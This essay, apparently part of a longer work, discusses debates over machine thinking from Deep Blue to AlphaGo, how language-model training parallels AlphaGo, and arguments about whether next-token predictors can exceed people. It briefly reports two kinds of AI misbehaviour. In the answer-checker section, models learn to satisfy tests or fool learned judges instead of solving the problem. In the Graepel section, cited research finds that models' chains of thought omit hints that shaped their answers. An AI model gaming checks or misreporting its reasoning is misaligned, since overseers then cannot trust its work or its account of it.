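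The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had treated chess as a creative pursuit in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the newspaper. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Hofstadter still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

When Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he wrote that denying Deep Blue thinks about chess "is like saying an airplane doesn't really fly". Hofstadter and McDermott agreed on the facts, but McDermott likened thinking to flying, which is the achievement, while Hofstadter likened it to flapping, which is one of several ways to fly.

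A contributor to a 1997 mailing-list discussion, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, remarked that calling Deep Blue unintelligent because it used different principles from people was like denying that the Wright brothers' airplane flew because it was unlike a bird. The analogy works well against that argument, but it can't decide by itself whether Deep Blue could think. Everyone agrees that the test of flight is whether the machine stays in the air. Chess strength has an equally clear test, which Deep Blue passed, but there is no agreed test for thinking.

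McDermott's main argument was that any real explanation of intelligence must build it from unintelligent parts, as brains presumably do with neurons. He was answering critics who said that Deep Blue did not understand positions but searched through millions of sequences "blindly". A grandmaster might, without being aware of it, compare the position with 10,000 others from memory, and the right idea would then seem to arrive as an insight. A computer that made the same comparisons would look blind because anyone could watch it make them.

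McDermott's argument shows that a visible, mechanical procedure is no evidence against intelligence, but it doesn't show that Deep Blue was intelligent, and he didn't claim that it did. He grants at the outset that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win at chess but couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game afterwards. He settled on calling it "a 'little bit' intelligent". According to Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think*, the New York Times ran a shorter version of the article under the title "Yes, Computers Can Think", which is a stronger claim than McDermott made.

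A Washington Examiner columnist called Deep Blue a "brute" because it had every recorded grandmaster opening in its memory, but still described the second game of the rematch as unlike anything seen before.

### Moved goalposts and fair corrections

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, noted that IBM itself said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, apparently taking the term to mean imitation of human thought. Korf replied that Deep Blue's search was among the oldest techniques in AI. He also observed that successful branches such as computer vision had become separate fields, leaving AI with only its failures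 and projects too new to judge.

Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, complained that people discounted Deep Blue because its algorithms were old. Davies argued that their age, if anything, showed that the early researchers had found the right algorithms and only lacked fast enough computers. Dean remarked on AlphaGo's standard parts but drew no conclusion from them about its strength, and so avoided the mistake Davies described.

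Still, a person who thinks less of a machine after learning how it works may be reasoning correctly. Let G mean that a program has broad intelligence, and T that it beats the world champion at some game. By Bayes' rule, the odds of G after the win are

P(G | T) / P(not G | T) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(T | G) / P(T | not G)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a program a 10% chance of having broad intelligence. They think a broadly intelligent program would win 90% of the time and any other program 1% of the time. After a win, the odds of broad intelligence are 1/9 × 90 = 10, or a probability of 91%. If they then learn that a special-purpose search without broad intelligence can win half the time, the odds fall to 1/9 × 1.8 = 0.2, and the probability to 17%.

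This correction is fair, because the win was only indirect evidence of broad intelligence, and learning how the program worked showed that the evidence was weak. But the match directly measured the program's strength at the game, so it is a mistake to think Deep Blue played chess less well after learning how it chose its moves.

McDermott's argument also provides a test for the remark "It only searches." If people would have been just as disappointed by any other mechanism, their disappointment is not evidence about this one. The remark is informative when the speaker can name a mechanism that would have impressed them and a task on which the two mechanisms would perform differently.

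By these standards, the doubts of 2016 hold up fairly well. LeCun and Langford stated their reservations as questions that an experiment could answer, and DeepMind answered two of them. Someone who attributed AlphaGo's victory to human games, then found another reason to dismiss the same playing strength in AlphaGo Zero, would have been moving the goalposts. Searle did not do this, because he had always required consciousness, but no game result could have met that requirement.

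In 1996 the forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" for computers would be, and suggested playing Go. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that after Deep Blue's win, Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued that the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. AlphaGo passed Saffo's test. It passed Bringsjord's only in the limited sense of "creative" that Lee and Hassabis used, because a Go move, unlike a story, has a definite purpose.

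### Views ten years later

In March 2026, Hassabis still described move 37 as a "single creative play" and as the sign that DeepMind had the techniques to start on real scientific problems. DeepMind's later work on protein structures, which won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize, supports the claim about its techniques, but a Go move could not have established that claim in advance.

Lee's account had become more personal by the time of an interview published on 31 August 2026. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다* (연, 2026) quotes him calling himself the first person to lose his job to AI. He had wanted to show other players new directions in Go. Once he had to follow AI instead, the work lost its meaning for him, and he retired in 2019. He says that he learned Go as an art, which should have no right answers, and that players now study it from what is in effect an answer sheet.

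In a July lecture, Lee said that AI had widened the gap between players because the strongest ones make better use of it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). He described AI as overwhelmingly capable within limited domains and said that people set the direction.

Lee Sedol said he would play the match again, and regretted only that he had known too little about AI and prepared too little for it. Better preparation might have helped, because Fan Hui had found a serious weakness in AlphaGo before the match and DeepMind's team doubted it could fix such problems in time. But it would not have helped for long, because within a year AlphaGo Master was far stronger.

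## Which parts of a language model correspond to parts of AlphaGo

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first networks to copy people and then improved on the copy through self-play. Companies now train language models in a similar order. A model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. It then practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In use, the model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer, and may make several attempts at the same problem. Each part has a rough counterpart in AlphaGo:

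| AlphaGo | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network trained on human games | Pretrained model | Writers of text have no common goal |
| Self-play | Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | No opponent |
| Tree search | Chain of thought and repeated sampling | No explicit tree |
| Rules that decide who won | Answer checker | Only some tasks have one |

### Pretraining and the copied policy

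The pretrained model and AlphaGo's first policy network are the closest match of the four. Both learned by minimising the same error, and both give a probability to every possible next step.

AlphaGo and language models both learned from human records, but the records differ. The players in AlphaGo's training data were all trying to win, so a likely move was usually a reasonable one. People write to inform, sell, joke or deceive, and the most likely continuation of a question may be a popular wrong answer. However, text also includes worked solutions, arguments and corrections, while Go records contain only moves. A language model can therefore learn to write out the steps that lead to an answer, which a network that outputs only Go moves cannot do.

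AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it is much harder to train a language model without human text. Even when two Go players move at random, one of them wins, so self-play produces something to learn from in the first game. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, which almost never solves an equation or passes a software test. It therefore has to learn to copy human text until some success is likely, and only then can it start learning from practice.

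### Practice without an opponent

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes this kind of practice. The company took a pretrained model and trained a version called R1-Zero on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without worked solutions to copy. A program compared the model's final answer with the known one or ran its code against tests. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

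The method makes a group of attempts at each problem. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Leaving aside some safeguards that keep each step small, the attempt then changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ ∝ A_i · ∂ ln p_θ(text of attempt i | problem) / ∂θ

This is close to the REINFORCE rule that DeepMind used in 2016. The group's average reward replaces the position's expected result, so the method needs no value network. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

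Self-play avoids this trouble because the opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the games close. A fixed set of problems does not adjust in this way. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a partial substitute, in which one model both sets programming tasks and solves them. It earns a reward for setting tasks that it solves sometimes but not always, and a program checks the answers. Their models still started from pretraining on human text.

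AlphaGo Zero also received more information from each attempt than R1-Zero did. Its search produced a new target for every move, with a probability for each of 362 choices, whereas R1-Zero received a single judgment on a text of perhaps thousands of tokens. The blogger mohammed840, in *AlphaGo, Search, and Automated AI Research*, emphasises that search provides a stronger training signal than the result of a whole game. DeepSeek's kind of reinforcement learning is therefore closer to the self-play stage of 2016, which improved a copied network by about one amateur rank, than to the loop that took AlphaGo Zero from random moves to superhuman play. This similarity in method does not imply the same limit on the gains.

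### What the practice adds

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. They usually compare the models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but 256 attempts have a 99.4% chance of including a solution.

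*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but as the number of attempts grew, the pretrained models caught up and then passed them. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

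Training can make a model better at solving problems in one attempt but worse when it gets many attempts. In a hypothetical case, a model solves problem X 30% of the time and problem Y 2% of the time before training. Training raises X to 90% and lowers Y to zero. The average score at one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only X. AlphaGo's self-play seems to have narrowed its policy network in a similar way.

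*ProRL*, by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia, supports the other side. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the original had been weakest. The original had already learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, so the experiment tests what longer practice adds, not what practice adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

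The two results are compatible, since Yue and colleagues studied particular models and training runs, and longer or more varied training may do more. Their measure also has a weakness as a test of whether training adds anything new. AlphaGo Zero's random starting network gave every legal move some probability, so with enough attempts it too would have produced a superhuman game, but it would be odd to conclude from this that training added nothing.

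It matters how many attempts count as "enough". If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, one attempt in ten billion succeeds. The model might learn the steps separately from easier problems, and if each became 90% reliable, the whole solution would succeed 35% of the time. Training would then have taught the model to solve a problem that it could not have solved before in any realistic number of attempts.

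Results in chess are less encouraging. In its brief practice without search, Leela's BT4 network corrected none of the puzzle moves it had rated very unlikely. DeepSeek's method has the same basic limitation, because a model cannot learn from a success it never produces.

### Chain of thought, repeated sampling and the tree

A chain of thought partly corresponds to AlphaGo's tree search, because both let the system use more computation on a harder problem. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can store a partial result, follow an idea, find a contradiction and go back. As DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

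In AlphaGo, a rule separate from the networks chose which move to explore next. In a chain of thought, the model's next-token probabilities determine which alternatives it tries, how good they look and when it stops. AlphaGo's rule also gave a bonus to unvisited moves, but nothing similar forces a language model to return to an idea it has neglected. If a model starts on a certain approach in one attempt out of 10,000, it needs about 6,900 independent attempts for an even chance of trying that approach at least once.

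Repeated sampling means making many attempts and choosing among them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model try to fix faults in real software. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt worked for 56% of the faults, and software tests could pick out the working fixes. Without a checker, people usually take the most common answer. This works for the same reason that a model that copies weak chess players can beat them, but it fails when most attempts share a mistake.

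Independent attempts also make no use of the results of earlier attempts. Suppose a problem has five steps, each with ten options, only one of which is right. Guessing the whole sequence takes 100,000 attempts on average. If a judge can recognise the right option at each step, it takes at most 50 trials. Tree search has an advantage over independent attempts because it uses these intermediate judgments, so it loses that advantage if the judge is bad.

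People have built explicit search trees for language models. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model proposes several next steps, rates the results and drops the poor ones. On a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, the method raised GPT-4's success rate to 74%, from 4% with an ordinary chain of thought. mohammed840 considers it one of the clearest attempts to test whether AlphaGo's approach works for language, though not an AlphaGo for language. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its theorem-proving system AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, because it combines language models with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning.

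For a time, many people expected search to be the general way forward. The forum post *Reasoning is not search* explains why. Search had made AlphaGo and AlphaZero better than the best human players, while AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played video games without it, had not become convincingly superhuman. Rumours that an OpenAI project called Q* used search led several groups to try Monte Carlo tree search with language models.

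DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo-style search and reported that it failed. Its researchers found that text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and they could not train a value model good enough to guide the search. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ lines of play in Go. Most of those texts are nonsense that a good prior would exclude, so the lack of a reliable value model was probably the harder problem. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind moved from AlphaProof to a Gemini language model that did the whole task, as its researcher Yi Tay discussed on the podcast Latent Space.

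### Answer checkers and the win condition

Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, as Dean points out. Eric Jang, a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Go programs train under the Tromp–Taylor version of the rules because it is completely unambiguous.

In Go, winning under the rules is the whole aim, so rewarding wins rewards exactly what is wanted. Some tasks for language models come close to this. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof by fixed rules. Software tests are less reliable, since a program can pass them and still be wrong, and a model may learn to satisfy the tests instead of solving the problem. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

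No program can check an essay, a business plan or a diagnosis with no known outcome the way one can check who won a game of Go. Developers can train another model to judge the answers, which is the nearest thing to AlphaGo's value network. But that network learned from games whose results were certain, while such a judge learns from people's opinions or from other models. DeepSeek avoided learned judges when training R1-Zero because a model under long training may find answers that the judge wrongly rates highly.

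Pebblebed's *Introducing Nous*, an investor's blog post about a chess engine, warns that much current AI work relies on a system's judgment of its own output, and that language has no answer key for checking that judgment. The second claim is too broad, because many programming and mathematics problems do have answer keys, but it applies to open-ended writing and advice.

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes between closed and open spaces in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that a machine can find things people cannot when it plays by fixed rules or works from clean data, but argues that science also involves agreeing on what counts as data. Training a language model on checkable problems therefore gives it practice in the part of its work that most resembles a game, and how far that practice carries over to the rest has to be measured.

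### Graepel's argument

Thore Graepel thinks language models' lack of search is decisive. In *Don't Be Fooled: LLMs Don't Reason*, an essay for MIT Technology Review in early October 2026, he argues that people misread move 37 as a flash of machine intuition. 机器之心 describes the essay and the quarrel that followed in detail.

Graepel uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. AlphaGo's networks supplied the intuition and its search tested that intuition against possible futures. Left to itself, the policy network would have passed over move 37. In Graepel's view, language models are System 1 taken to an extreme. He accepts that chain of thought brings real gains, especially in mathematics and programming, but considers it the same next-token prediction continued for longer, with no separate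 mechanism for reasoning. He names three shortcomings:

1. The model has no explicit record of its hypotheses, its confidence in each, the evidence and the open questions, which it could revise as information arrives and which people could inspect.
2. Its knowledge is not separate from its way of using that knowledge, because both are tangled up in the network's weights.
3. Its chain of thought is often a story made up afterwards, while the answer came about in another way.

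Graepel proposes a system that keeps such a record, as AlphaGo kept its search tree. Language models would suggest steps, such as a deduction, a calculation or an experiment. A separate judge would score each step by how much uncertainty it removed, and would change the record only when the evidence supported the change. He concedes that this is much harder than Go, because in the real world a system sees only part of the situation and often can't tell what an action will do.

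His account of move 37 agrees with the published design of AlphaGo, but his objection to chain of thought is weaker. AlphaGo's search also consisted largely of running the same networks repeatedly, so repetition can't disqualify a chain of thought. The difference is that AlphaGo had a separate set of rules for storing the results and choosing what to examine next.

AlphaGo also meets Graepel's standards only in part. Its search tree was an explicit record, and it determined the move. But everything AlphaGo had learned about good shape or safe groups was in its networks' weights, which are as hard to inspect as a language model's. When it misjudged the position after Lee's wedge in game four, the tree would have shown a favourable number but not the reason for it.

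### LeCun, Duvenaud and the third charge

Yann LeCun praised the essay and said that real reasoning must involve search and that language models cannot search. This fairly describes a model that writes one answer from start to finish without weighing alternatives. It doesn't fit AlphaProof, unless a language model with a search attached no longer counts as a language model, in which case the dispute is partly about definitions.

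David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that people fail all three of Graepel's tests, and asked whether he himself could count as reasoning by that standard. Graepel answered that a person alone reasons badly, reasons much better with pen and paper, and reasons really well only by strictly following the scientific method, because structure protects people from the biases of their stream of thought. Duvenaud then said that giving language models similar tools should, by Graepel's definition, make them reason too, and asked whether Graepel was planning to do this.

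Psychologists have long had evidence for Duvenaud's point about made-up explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right, though none of them mentioned its position as a reason. If invented explanations ruled out reasoning, people would not reason either. But Duvenaud's reply does not resolve Graepel's practical worry. Someone who has to find the error in a diagnosis needs a true record of how it was reached, whether a person or a machine made it.

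The third charge is the easiest to test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic inserted hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used such a hint, its chain of thought included this fact only 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers could cut out half of the reasoning with little loss of performance. It also cites a position paper in which Subbarao Kambhampati's research group asks colleagues to stop treating these intermediate tokens as traces of thought.

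The experiment with hints shows that a chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer. Cutting text from the chain of thought gives weaker evidence that the text has no effect, because the text may be repetitive. Halving AlphaGo's search also weakened its play only slightly, even though the search produced its moves.

Another reader thought Graepel's claim absurd or irrelevant, given how much language models can already do. Graepel asked whether the models were reliable where no one could check them, whether they had produced a strong new scientific theory, and whether the reader would let one choose a medical treatment. The reader conceded "not yet", but blamed current reinforcement learning methods rather than the design of the models. People who agree on every present failure could still disagree about the cause, so only further progress, or the lack of it, can settle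 the matter.

Graepel has a commercial stake in the answer. After leaving Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, he founded Metis Reasoning in London with three others. Butcher (2026), in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*, writes that the company is said to be raising a large round of investment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, the company opens its white paper with move 37 and claims that no amount of scaling can solve certain problems of language models. Graepel's co-founder Piers Ingram said more bluntly that in high-stakes work "the arguments that the models come up with basically can't be trusted". The company has not yet shown that its own design does better.

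### Human patterns

In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach said that AlphaGo does not play like a human, while language models work by reproducing human patterns. Unlike Graepel's argument, which is about how the systems choose, this contrast is about what they learned from.

Bach's contrast fits AlphaGo Zero and a purely pretrained language model. It fits the AlphaGo that beat Lee less well, because that version used human patterns to decide which moves to examine first. It also does not fully describe models after reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read and mixed several languages, unlike the solutions people usually write. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered performance. Training by results can evidently move a language model away from human habits, as self-play did in Go, though the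 language model starts with far more of them.

### Chess by general language models

General language models and dedicated chess networks can both choose chess moves from a transformer's output, but they differ enormously in playing strength.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model with which Carlini played chess in 2023, was unusually good at the game. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) estimated its rating at about 1,750 and found illegal moves in 16% of its games. If it made 40 moves in a typical game, that is about one illegal move in 230. Many later models played worse, though they were better at most other things. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moved at random. Many could not finish their games properly or win consistently, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves.

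Google's Kaggle site runs Game Arena, a competition for general models. At its first chess event, in August 2025, a model that made an illegal move got three more tries and forfeited the game if they all failed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against OpenAI's o3 this way, each within eight moves. In February 2026 Google reported that two of its own models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led Game Arena's chess ratings. Those ratings come from games between language models, so they can't be compared with a person's or a chess engine's.

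By contrast, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues had a small fraction of the parameters of a leading general model when it earned its rating of 2,895 against people. Even Zhang and colleagues' smaller networks, which copied weak players, reached about 1,500.

Several things could explain the gap. Chess is a tiny part of a general model's training, and most of its chess data is discussion or records of human moves, while Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish. The records matter a good deal. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) disclosed that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1,800 or higher. A general model may also have to work out the position from a list of moves, while the dedicated network receives the position as input.

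The illegal moves are partly due to a difference in the surrounding software. AlphaZero's program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, so its network cannot play one. Doing the same for a language model would prevent the forfeits but would not make the remaining moves good.

Most of these measurements are of models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may play far better. A model that can run programs could also copy Stockfish's moves, but the result would then mostly measure Stockfish's strength.

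## What the precedent supports about the abilities of language models

People bring AlphaGo into the debate about language models from two directions. Those who doubt that the models can surpass people reason roughly as follows, and their opponents offer AlphaGo as a counterexample:

1. A language model is a next-token predictor.
2. A predictor cannot exceed the people whose output it learned to predict.
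3. Therefore language models cannot exceed people.

Those who expect the models to surpass people cite AlphaGo as evidence:

1. AlphaGo was a next-move predictor, and it surpassed the best people.
2. A language model is a next-token predictor.
3. Therefore language models will surpass people.

The first argument is a dismissal and the second an extrapolation. Both depend on the word "predictor" keeping one meaning from start to finish.

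### What "predictor" has to mean in the dismissal

Much of the dismissal's appeal comes from the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Their worries included biased text and readers who mistake fluency for understanding. They accepted that such a system could succeed at tasks that require only the manipulation of linguistic form, and they did not say that human ability is the limit on those tasks, so the dismissal claims more than they did.

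For the dismissal to work, some single meaning of "predictor" must make both of its premises true:

| Meaning of "predictor" | Does it fit current language models? | Does it keep a system from exceeding people? |
|---|---|---|
| Emits one step at a time | Yes | No, as AlphaGo showed |
| Learned only by matching records | Only until reinforcement learning begins | Not if its teachers are weak; unknown if they are the best |
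| Works by surface association, without look-ahead | Not where researchers have traced the mechanism | Probably, in tasks too large for a table of answers |

No row of the table supports both premises, and AlphaGo settles only the top row. If "next-move predictor" describes how a system was trained, AlphaGo is a poor counterexample, because its network trained only to imitate people came nowhere near beating Lee Sedol without help. Chess models that outplayed the weak players they had learned from are better counterexamples.

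### When predicting is harder than doing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI, argues against the second premise with an example from outside games. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the page could choose two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the text from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it.

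Writing a line such as "8633, 89, 97", which gives a product and then its two prime factors, smaller first, takes one multiplication. A model that can only narrow the second number to the primes below 100 has 25 candidates, so its average error is ln 25, about 3.2. A model that can factor 8,633 gives 89 a probability of 1 and has no error. When the primes have hundreds of digits, the writer can still multiply them easily, but no known practical method can factor the product on an ordinary computer.

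In general, the average error of a model q on text from a source p is

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) is the part of the text that nobody could predict from what came before, and D(p‖q), which is never negative, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. Training can keep lowering the error until D reaches zero. Nothing special happens at the point where the model predicts as well as a person. *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* says that language models have already passed that point and predict the next token better than people do.

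Yudkowsky concludes that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". Several readers who accepted the main point objected to this sentence. One replied that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than getting through life as an ordinary person, but predicting it as well as GPT-4 did may not be. Another objected that the difficulty of the training task doesn't tell us what kind of system the training produces. Yudkowsky's examples show that imitation is not inherently limited to human ability, but they give no reason to expect that a particular model, with limited size and training, will exceed it.

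Yudkowsky's own example of an actress shows a further difficulty. An actress who knew you well enough to predict your mistakes would make those mistakes when playing you, so the audience would never find out that she might be much cleverer than you. Similarly, a pure predictor of human text uses its skill to work out what a person will write, including the errors, and someone who simply reads its output gets those errors back. AlphaGo likewise needed something other than its prediction of human play to choose move 37.

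Reinforcement learning can lead a language model to produce something other than the continuation it predicts. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, another page that accompanies the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls the difference "steering". A model may predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and yet give it another ending, because its training discouraged swearing. The same page argues that a model able to predict a physics professor's answer to a new question must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. That inference is sound for a model that consistently gets such answers right, but whether any model does so has to be measured.

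### The player who learns to win, and the brain that predicts

McGoldrick contrasts a chess player that copies grandmasters with one that plays to win, and the contrast fits this change in training. Downes (2026), who finds the argument convincing, quotes McGoldrick's point that the second player also learns "from games generated by its own exploration". During pretraining, the right next token is the one in the document. When a model practises on a mathematics problem, its attempt has no document to match, and training rewards whole attempts that reach the right answer.

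The finished model still produces one token at a time, so the label is still true of it in the output sense, as it is of Deep Blue. McGoldrick's second player is also idealised: it knows the chance of winning after every move, whereas a language model starts from human habits and learns from a limited number of its own attempts.

Scott Alexander objects on Astral Codex Ten that the dismissal confuses levels of description. Besides the analogy with evolution, he draws on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. If a tiger appears, knowing something about tigers is the best way to predict what you will see and hear next. On this theory, a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum carries the one rather than predicting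 a teacher's words.

If the theory is right, anyone who infers from a model's training that it cannot think must say the same of people, so the inference is bad. The two kinds of prediction may still teach different amounts, because a child can drop a cup to see what happens, while a model in pretraining can only read about dropped cups. Alexander also expects some differences between human and machine algorithms to matter, and attributes them to what each had to predict.

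### Planning a rhyme

Alexander's example of line breaks shows a complicated mechanism at work on a single token. Evidence about whether models look ahead comes from a March 2025 study, recounted in *The Cathedral and the Stones*, in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented possible rhyme words before it had written the line that led up to them.

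In their best-known example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the end of the first line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in activity for "green" instead, the model changed the words leading up to the ending so that "green" made sense there, although the line no longer rhymed.

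These interventions, like those on Leela's chess network, test for causation. Their results contradict the claim that a language model works out one token at a time with no regard for what comes later. The models plan only a short way ahead, though, and rhyme is a favourable case, because a poet who ignores the end of the line will usually fail to rhyme. *The Cathedral and the Stones* also cites a 2026 follow-up by Maar and colleagues as confirming that such planning is universal, but a study of a limited set of models can show little more than that it is common. Planning also does not imply skill, since a planned poem can still be bad.

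### The gap in the extrapolation

AlphaGo is enough to refute the claim that no predictor can exceed people, but one success cannot establish that every predictor will. Chess provides a counterexample, since many general language models of 2025 were also next-token predictors and could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random.

The argument needs the further premise that whatever made AlphaGo better than people is also at work in the language model on the task in question. A programming problem with good tests offers much of what AlphaGo had, such as clear results and practice that is easy to repeat, while a hiring decision offers almost none of it.

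*If Anyone Builds It* avoids the extrapolation by leaving open whether language models will surpass people. It argues only that human text is no fundamental barrier, since training strengthens whatever patterns work, whether or not people ever used them. But which patterns work depends on the training target. When the target is a human's next move, training makes the model less likely to choose a better move that people don't play. This is why the DeepMind network that better predicted professionals' moves was the weaker Go player. When the target is winning, the argument is right as long as the system sometimes tries the better move.

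In 1997, according to the same page, some people expected computers to need another hundred years to master Go, but it took nineteen. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims that machines will not do something soon, but it is not a basis for predicting when they will do anything else.

### Proofs that no person had found

In October 2026, language models did in mathematics what AlphaGo had done in Go. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Under the conjecture, a wave that comes to a focus cannot stay extremely focused, so at a typical moment it is much less concentrated than at its peak.

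杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved local smoothing for two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl had proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025. The key to the model's proof was a new auxiliary differential equation. The proof dates from 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, existed by the next day.

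The other result concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", each with three parts. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the n variables satisfies them all. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, and cleverer algorithms had reduced the base from 2 to about 1.3. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that there is a limit to how far the base can be reduced. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes it as the claim that the time needed in the worst case is exponential. More exactly, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest formulas.

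Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm that, for any δ > 0, solves 3-SAT in less than 2^(δn) time once n, the number of variables, is large enough. It also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model had refuted the hypothesis independently.

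These results show that the dismissal's conclusion is false, whatever one thinks of its premises. Nobody had written down either proof, so no model could have copied one. Recombining known techniques can also produce a new proof, as computer scientist Henry Yuen describes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. Yuen had proved a weak form of a theorem in 2016 and left the strong form open. OpenAI's proof of the strong form starts where Yuen's paper ended and gets further with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably knew "in some collective fashion", but that no one person had put together. Most human proofs also combine known techniques in new ways, so anyone who says the models stayed within their sources because they only recombined what people knew would have to say that mathematicians rarely go beyond their sources either.

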